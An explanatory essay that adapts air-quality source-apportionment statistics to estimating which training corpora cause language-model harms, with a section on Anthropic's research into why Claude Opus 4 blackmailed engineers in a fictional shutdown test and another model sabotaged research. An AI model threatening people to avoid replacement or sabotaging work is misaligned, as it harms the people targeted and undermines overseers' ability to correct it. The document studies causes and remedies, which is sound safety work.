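An interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The bootstrap intervals contained it less often, so they were too short. The larger data sets gave shorter intervals, which contained the true value less often than those from the small data sets. Paatero and colleagues suggest that some intervals from the small data sets were so wide that they could hardly fail to contain it.

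Displacement had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave the program the exact sizes of the measurement errors, which an analyst with real data rarely knows. When they misstated the errors and fitted one factor too many, displacement showed factors swapping identities with little change in the fit, a sign that the data do not determine the solution.

This warning may not appear with real data. Brown and colleagues applied the methods to three real data sets and found no swaps with displacement alone, even when they fitted more factors than the data seemed to support. For measurements taken beside a Las Vegas motorway, the bootstrap also recovered all four factors every time, but when they combined the two methods, factors swapped in 46% of runs. Either method alone would have made that solution look more secure than it was.

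None of the three reliably captures modelling error. If an analyst leaves wood smoke off the list of sources, all three may give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate of vehicle exhaust's contribution.

### The same procedures for corpora

To bootstrap an exposure share, an auditor would repeatedly resample the texts the model wrote, keeping texts from the same prompt together. The auditor would also resample the known documents used to measure the corpus profiles, because resampling only the model's texts would treat the profiles as exact. After each round of resampling, the auditor would solve for the shares again.

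The bootstrap for a regression of harm rates on mixture weights resamples whole training runs. The scatter of the runs around the fitted formula includes seed error, so the bootstrap captures that error even if the developer trained each mixture only once. But a few unusual runs may provide most of the information. In the earlier example with 20 runs, the forum archive and the fiction corpus had equal weights in all but two. About 12% of bootstrap data sets would leave out both of those runs, making it impossible to separate the two corpora. The developer should report how often this happens, because dropping the failed fits without saying so would make the remaining estimates look too precise.

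To use displacement, the developer would raise the forum's coefficient in steps, refitting the other coefficients each time, until Q had risen by 4. This would show how much of the forum's effect fiction and web pages could account for. The length of the resulting interval depends heavily on the error the developer assumes for each run. With the budget above, entering only the 0.95 points from prompts instead of the total of 3.1 would make the interval about 3.3 times too short.

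The combined method is useful when the corpora are hard to separate and the developer does not know the seed error. Refitting a formula with 20 coefficients takes almost no time and needs no new training runs.

The choice of taxonomy needs a separate check. The analyst can repeat the calculation with two similar corpora merged, with one corpus split, and with a different formula, then report the range of results. This range may well be wider than a confidence interval, but it is not one, because the alternatives are not a random sample.

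### Joint regions and shares near zero

An interval for each corpus can be misleading because the shares depend on one another. In the earlier example where the web profile was exactly the average of the forum and fiction profiles, a model's writing could be all web pages, half forum and half fiction, or various blends of the three. Displacement would give these limits:

| Corpus | Lowest share | Highest share |
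|---|---|---|
| Forum archive | 0% | 50% |
| Fiction | 0% | 50% |
| Web pages | 0% | 100% |

A combination of shares can fail to fit the data even when each share is within its limits. In every solution that fits, the forum and fiction shares are equal. A blend of 50% forum, no fiction and 50% web pages keeps each share within its limits and adds up to 100%, but it would contain 50% slang, and the model's writing contains 40%. Paatero and colleagues give the same warning about their own intervals, which together form a box containing combinations that don't fit the data.

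A joint region contains only the combinations of shares that fit. The simplest way to report one is to publish the complete list of shares from each run of the combined method. Readers can then calculate an interval for any quantity, such as the forum and fiction shares together. In this example the bootstrap alone could miss the problem, because if the program always settled on the middle of the possible range, it would give nearly the same shares for every resample.

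Displacement stops when an entry reaches zero, so a lower limit of exactly zero means the data are consistent with the source being absent. In the synthetic tests, sea salt truly contributed 0.10 micrograms of fine particles. Displacement gave an interval of 0.00 to 0.69 with 50 samples and 0.06 to 0.18 with 261. A single "plus or minus" figure cannot describe an interval as lopsided as the first, so Paatero and colleagues recommend giving the upward and downward errors separately.

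Not allowing negative shares biases small estimates upwards. Suppose a model was not trained on a certain corpus, and the estimate of that corpus's share would have a standard error of 2 points if negative values were allowed. Replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average estimate from zero to 0.8%. An auditor who averaged the results for many such models would therefore attribute a small share to a corpus that none of them was trained on. For a share this small, an upper limit is more informative than a best estimate.

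Analysts should not cut the interval off at zero for impacts, or for contributions calculated by a method that allows negative values. Some text lowers the harm rate, so a cutoff would hide the possibility that a corpus was making the model safer.

### Known mixtures and intercomparison exercises

Researchers can test an exposure method by training small models on mixtures they choose and checking whether the method's intervals contain the true weights. If its 90% intervals are accurate, about 18 out of 20 should contain the true weight, and 14 or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time. The 20 shares should come from different mixtures, because shares in the same mixture are not independent. The test should include corpora with weights of 1% or 2%, and some with a weight of zero.

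Researchers have no equivalent test for a corpus's contribution to harm, because its true value depends on the rule for dividing the total. But they can test a predicted impact by retraining the model with several seeds.

Such tests do not show how much results vary when different people make the choices. European air-quality researchers have measured this by giving many teams the same data. *A new methodology to assess the performance and uncertainty of source apportionment* (Belis, Karagulian and colleagues, 2015) reports two of these exercises, which produced 47 sets of results. One used real samples from St Louis, and the other synthetic samples modelled on Milan, with eight sources whose contributions the organisers knew. The organisers did not tell the teams where the data came from.

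The organisers set the acceptance criterion in advance at a standard uncertainty of 50%, so an estimate that was wrong by nearly half could pass. Of 344 estimated contributions, 87% met the criterion. The pass rate was 85% for St Louis, where the reference was the average of the teams' own results, and 89% for the synthetic data. The teams' stated errors were much smaller than the permitted 50%, averaging 13% on the synthetic data. About 68% of these stated errors were consistent with the known noise in the data, and 19% were probably too small.

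Small sources were the hardest to estimate. Sea salt made up about 1% of the synthetic particles, and more than half of the estimates for it were well outside the limits, usually too high. Three-quarters of the stated errors for salt were too small. A forum archive with a weight of 2% would be nearly as small a source, and corpora are often harder to tell apart than salt and soot.

Different people using the same popular program generally got similar results, though outliers often came from less experienced analysts. *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM10 source apportionment* (Belis, Pernigotti and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger exercise with samples from Lens in northern France. For receptor models, 91% of the average contributions over the year were acceptable, but only 72% of the day-by-day series were. The true contributions were unknown, so the results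 were again compared with the participants' average, which would not reveal an error that most of them shared. Such an error is a real possibility because 31 of the 38 sets of results came from the same version of the EPA's program.

The exercise also compared the receptor models with models that simulate how emissions spread and react. The two types use different data, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement within one type. The simulations matched the receptor models on 83% of the averages but on only 25% to 34% of the daily series, depending on how finely the organisers divided the sources. FAIRMODE (2017), the European forum that ran the exercises, describes this kind of comparison as an indirect measure of overall uncertainty.

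An exercise for language models could follow the synthetic design. A developer would train a model on a secret mixture and give several teams its text, samples of the candidate corpora, and harm rates from a set of smaller models. The teams would return estimated shares and predicted impacts, with intervals for both. The developer would then score the shares against the true mixture and the impacts against new training runs. The acceptable error should depend on the decision. A 50% error may be acceptable for ranking corpora to investigate, but not for dividing legal damages.

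### A minimum standard for reporting a share

Brown and colleagues list what a PMF study should report, including the number of resamples, the percentiles, and how often the bootstrap failed to recover each factor. A similar standard for a corpus's share would require the following:

1. **Quantity.** State whether the figure is an exposure share, a contribution or an impact. For a contribution, give the rule and the background. For an impact, give the size of the change and the text that replaced the corpus.
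2. **Harm test.** Give the number of independent questions, the judge's error rates against human labels, and settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering.
3. **Training runs.** Give the number of runs of each mixture and the spread between them. If there was only one, say that the error bars exclude seed error.
4. **Corpora.** List every corpus, explain how the analyst counted shared documents, and show the results under at least one other reasonable list. Brown and colleagues advise that if one solution fits badly and the data do not determine the alternative, the analyst should report both.
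5. **Intervals.** Name the method, the layers of error it covers, and the number of failed or rejected fits. Publish the joint results, and give an upper limit for any share that could be zero.
6. **Validation.** Report how often the same method's intervals contained the truth on known mixtures, including small corpora.

A result that met the first three requirements might read: "Replacing the forum archive (2% of tokens) with web pages changed the harm rate by −2.0 points (95% interval −5.1 to +1.1), based on nine runs of each mixture and 1,000 independent questions per run, with the judge's error rates given separately."

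## Which curation decisions an apportionment can support

Air regulators accept source apportionment as evidence, but they use it alongside other models when deciding which emissions to cut. The EPA's *Air Pollutant Receptor Modeling*, a web page updated in February 2026, describes receptor models as a "natural complement" to other air-quality models. US states use receptor models in their air-quality plans to identify the sources of air-quality problems. The EPA considers one such model, chemical mass balance, ideal for local breaches of air-quality limits and useful for checking emissions inventories, neither of which requires predicting the effect of a new rule.

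European regulators have published guidance on which apportionment method suits which decision. Developers would benefit from a similar guide for training corpora, because an estimate that helps them choose what to audit may still be useless for deciding what to delete.

### The European guidance

The current guidance, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is *A fitness-for-purpose guide (V 4.0)* (Clappier, Thunis and colleagues, 2022). It warns that using a method outside its range of applicability puts air-quality management at risk. *CT1* (Clappier and Pirovano, 2022), a presentation given while the guide was being prepared, summarises the recommendations for four kinds of method.

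| Method | Recommended use |
|---|---|
| Simulating a cut in emissions | Identifying sources and measuring their effects for planning, but only for cuts of a tested size if the pollutant reacts in the air |
| Tagging emissions in a simulation | Identifying sources, and measuring their effects if pollution rises in proportion to emissions |
| Receptor models, such as CMB | Identifying and measuring sources, but only if pollution rises in proportion to emissions |
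| Subtracting a background site's reading from a city's | Not recommended for planning |

The reason for this ranking is a property that Thunis and colleagues, in the 2020 edition of the guide, call dynamicity. A method is dynamic if the amounts it assigns to sources reflect how pollution changes when emissions change. They treat this as the one essential property for planning. They add that when pollutants react, the best target may be a scarce substance with a critical role rather than the largest source, and that this is hard to explain to policymakers.

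The fourth method, subtracting a background reading, works only if the background is the same everywhere and the source doesn't affect the background site. In a close equivalent for language models, an auditor might compare two companies' released models and attribute the difference in harm rates to a corpus that only one company used. This would work only if the two models were alike in every other respect, which they never are.

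Thunis and colleagues do recommend receptor models for measuring natural dust and the salt and sand spread on winter roads. These materials mostly don't take part in complex reactions, and inventories give only uncertain estimates of them. Road salt and sand also have a recognisable composition. The nearest equivalent for a language model is copied text. If the harm is that a model reproduces private phone numbers, an analyst can search for them in the corpora and count how many appear in each. The count is a reasonable measure of each corpus's contribution, although the analyst still needs a rule for dividing responsibility when a phone number appears in two corpora.

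### Six decisions about corpora

The table applies the same approach to harms that a model learns but does not copy. It gives the weakest evidence that would be enough for each decision.

| Decision | Quantity needed | Weakest adequate evidence | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to audit first | A rough ranking by exposure share or attribution score | One screening method, tested on a known mixture | Treating a low rank as proof of safety |
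| Dropping a corpus | Impact of removing it and adding the planned replacement | Several retrained models with and without it, tested after post-training | Expecting harm to fall by the corpus's contribution |
| Lowering its weight | Impact of a cut of the planned size | A regression on runs that varied this corpus independently | Scaling down the effect of complete removal |
| Filtering within it | Impact of removing the flagged documents | Models retrained on the filtered text, and a check of what the filter removed | Judging the filter by how bad the removed text looks |
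| Adding a counterweight corpus | Impact of adding it | Runs with and without it, tested on situations it does not describe | Concluding that the opposite kind of text caused the harm |
| Assigning blame or liability | Contribution under an agreed rule, or the impact of leaving the corpus out | Results under several rules, or models retrained without the corpus | Presenting an exposure share as a share of the fault |

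The first decision tolerates the most error, because a bad ranking only wastes some of the auditor's time. But a corpus containing a few hundred harmful planted documents could still rank last, so an auditor should also check some low-ranked corpora chosen at random.

When cutting a source's weight, developers can use a method from air-quality modelling that Thunis and colleagues call source allocation. Modellers simulate moderate cuts to find the range in which doubling a cut doubles its effect and the effects of cutting different sources add up. Within that range, they can divide the total effect among the sources and use the results for planning. Suppose cutting a forum archive's weight by a quarter lowers the harm rate by 0.5 points and halving it lowers the rate by 1.0. If the effect of cutting fiction is also proportional and adds to the forum's, the developer can estimate the effect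 of any combination of cuts up to a half from a few results. The developer can't assume that deleting the forum archive would lower the rate by 2.0 points, because deletion is outside the tested range.

Assigning blame is the only one of the six decisions that may require parts that add up to the whole, and forcing them to add up can hide uncertainty. Clappier and Pirovano describe a proposal to label ammonium nitrate "not apportionable" in receptor model results, because the model can't be used to identify which emitters released the gases that formed it. An expert in a dispute over a language model could do the same with an interaction between two corpora. The expert might, for example, assign 6 points to the forum and 2 to a collection of instructions, and report the other 12 as a joint effect. The parties or a court could then choose how to divide the 12 points without mistaking their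 choice for a measurement.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

A recent case combined two of these decisions, adding a counterweight corpus and assigning blame. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when it learned that it might be replaced. In one fictional scenario, the model reads a company's emails, which show that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

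In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three possible causes of this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. It might have spread from other training, such as training for ability. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They conclude that the third cause is largely responsible.

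The researchers make a fairly strong case that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test makes the model act on its own with software tools. When they added tool descriptions to the training conversations, the model improved faster on tests of this kind, even though the tools didn't help answer the requests. The effect was small but significant.

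They offer two main pieces of evidence that pretraining expectations filled the gap. The first comes from a related test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though the misbehaviour rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and that the model relied on other expectations when it played a different AI.

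The second is an experiment on the training text. The researchers further trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer to the test. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

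Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic's public statement was less cautious. As Leistner (2026) reports in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that the research is only vaguely related to this claim. (Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence.)

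### From a remedy to a cause

The claim about science fiction combines two steps, and the evidence is better for the first, that the behaviour came from pretraining and not from later training. A model with only ordinary chat training after pretraining apparently had a blackmail rate of 65%, so the behaviour did not require long reinforcement learning. Alignment also improved during the reinforcement learning that the researchers ran, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But they ran it only on tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it tests reasonably well whether safety training caused the blackmail, but only weakly whether training to make the model more capable did.

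The second step in the argument is that, within the pretraining text, stories about evil AIs were responsible. The main evidence is that the opposite kind of story succeeded, but a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, models trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs did about equally well whether or not the researchers had also filtered out discussion of AI. Filtering alone was much less effective, so the documents helped even when the supposed cause was largely absent.

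We can estimate how much the remedy's success should change someone's mind. Suppose good stories had a 90% chance of reducing blackmail if evil-AI stories were the cause, and a 70% chance if some other pretraining text was. A person who began with even odds should raise the probability that evil-AI stories were the cause to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

The exact numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever the remedy would probably work under either explanation.

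Anthropic's other remedies raise the same difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of these lowered its average misbehaviour rate on three tests from 22% to about 1%. But the size of a remedy's effect doesn't measure the share of misbehaviour due to a cause. If it did, the lack of such conversations would account for 95% of the misbehaviour, and bad expectations about AI would account for 71% of the blackmail, since the documents and stories removed 46 of the 65 points. These two figures come from different models and tests, so they needn't add up to 100%.

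The model could have learned the same behaviour from several other parts of the pretraining text. Novels and news reports describe people who use secrets to keep their jobs, and a model might apply that pattern to an AI facing replacement. The test also resembles the opening of a thriller, where a reader would expect an affair mentioned in an email to matter later. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story, an explanation that would fit crime fiction as well as science fiction.

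Misalignment fell when Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, which gives the science-fiction explanation some independent support. But the filter removed research papers and news as well as fiction, so the fall can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about evil AIs.

An inexpensive further test would compare the effects of training on three sets of new stories of equal length, one about kind AIs, one about honest employees who accept dismissal, and one about neither. If the employee stories reduced blackmail as much as the AI stories did, the model's expectations about AI in particular would look less important. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of their stories matter. The decisive test would be to remove stories about evil AIs from the pretraining data and retrain the model. This is difficult because the small models that researchers can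 afford to retrain can't carry out the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions partly because their models could not handle tests involving tools and long documents.

None of this undermines Anthropic's decision to add the new material. That decision depended on the effect of adding it, which the researchers measured directly in situations the documents did not describe. Their explanation was also useful, because it led them to try documents that resemble pretraining text. They report that Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. The evidence would be too weak to support some other decisions, such as deleting science fiction from the next pretraining run or telling science fiction writers that they caused the blackmail.

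### What filtering costs

Deleting text about AI would also remove much more than stories about AI villains. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. Filtering left only 453.5 billion unique tokens for a pretraining run of 500 billion.

The table shows what this did to the finished models' abilities, and compares it with adding documents about well-behaved AIs. The figures are percentages.

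| Training text | Average of seven tests | Spelling and characters (CUTE) | Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49 | 33 | 85 | 66 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 48 | 28 | 83 | 65 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 45 | 31 | 74 | 55 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 47 | 32 | 83 | 63 |

On these tests, filtering reduced performance less than adding documents did, but it was less effective against misalignment. Each mixture was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Tice and colleagues also suggest that a change in the order of the training text may have affected the model that received aligned documents throughout.

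Filtering out a subject mainly reduces a model's knowledge of that subject, and an average over general tests can miss the loss. None of the seven tests covers how AI systems fail, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of the subject and keep its average score. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably knew little about the considerations behind deceptive behaviour in AI. That ignorance might be welcome in a model that could use the knowledge to evade monitoring, but it would make the model a poor assistant for a safety researcher.

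Filters for toxic language can also disproportionately remove text written by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues found this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) when they examined the text that a list of banned words had excluded from C4, a widely used web dataset. A word that is an insult in one community can be ordinary speech in another, but a list of banned words treats both uses the same.

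Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in standard English and 20% of harmless posts in a dialect. The harm rate could fall as planned while the model became worse at understanding people who use the dialect. Neither the harm rate nor a general test in standard English would show this decline. To check for the problem, the developer can have speakers of the dialect label a sample of posts as harmful or harmless, then compare the filter's error rates across groups. This takes no training runs, so the developer should do it before applying the filter to a whole corpus.

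### A sequence from screening to retraining

A full training run like those by Tice and colleagues takes about 20,000 processor-hours, or $40,000, so developers need cheap ways to reject most proposals before retraining. The costs in the following sequence are for a model of the same size (6.9 billion parameters).

1. Write down the decision, the replacement text, the smallest fall in the harm rate that would justify the change, and the largest acceptable loss of ability. Stop if no plausible result would change the decision. Stop also if the current harm rate is smaller than the required fall, because no change could achieve it.

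2. Screen the corpora using exposure shares and document-level attribution scores. Choose two or three candidates, and add any that people suspect for other reasons. If the two methods disagree completely about the ranking, discard it and choose the candidates on other grounds.

3. Inspect what the change would remove. Read a random sample of the documents, search for copies in other corpora, and compare the filter's errors across dialects and subjects. Stop if most of the target text would survive elsewhere, or redesign the filter if it mainly removes harmless text.

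4. Run cheap experiments. For a change to midtraining, all the runs can start from the same pretrained model. Midtraining used 50 billion of about 550 billion tokens, so if cost is proportional to tokens, each run costs about $3,600. Adding text in a final stage of 1 billion tokens costs only about $70 a run. Repeat each version with several seeds, give every model the planned post-training, and stop if the results rule out a fall as large as the one required.

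5. Retrain from the beginning if the change affects pretraining and the earlier results justify the expense. Fix the number of runs in advance, because checking after every run and stopping at the first good result would exaggerate the benefit.

The fourth step can't replace the fifth for a corpus used throughout pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, misaligned documents made the finished model worse when they came late in training, but apparently made it better when they were present throughout. A developer who tested only late exposure would have drawn the wrong conclusion about exposure throughout training. Small models trained from the beginning are a better substitute, if they show the harm at all.

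The fifth step needs more full runs when the expected effect is smaller. Suppose again that harm rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that each test uses 1,000 independent prompts. Four runs of each mixture would cost $320,000 and give a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. Eighteen runs of each would cost $1.4 million and narrow the interval to about ±2.1 points.

If the developer requires a fall of 3 points, an observed fall of 9 points in the smaller experiment would be enough to go ahead, because the interval runs from 3.5 to 14.5. An observed fall of 1 point would not settle the decision. In the larger experiment, an observed fall of half a point would be a good reason to keep the corpus, because the interval would exclude a fall of more than 2.6 points.

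Many results will be inconclusive, and the developer then has to decide whether it would be worse to keep a harmful corpus or drop a harmless one. Dropping a small forum archive that adds nothing to the model's abilities may be cheaper than spending $1.4 million to find out whether it does harm, but the developer should describe this as a precaution, not as the removal of a known cause. Deleting a tenth of the pretraining text, or the only large collection of writing in a dialect, requires a stronger case.

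At the largest scale, developers usually can't afford a second run for comparison. Kutasov and colleagues describe testing remedies on smaller models, applying the successful ones to a large run, and watching for the expected improvement and for unexpected behaviour. A developer who does this should record the predicted harm rate before the run begins. If the rate at a checkpoint is well above the prediction, the developer can pause the run and test a different mixture from that checkpoint before paying for the rest.
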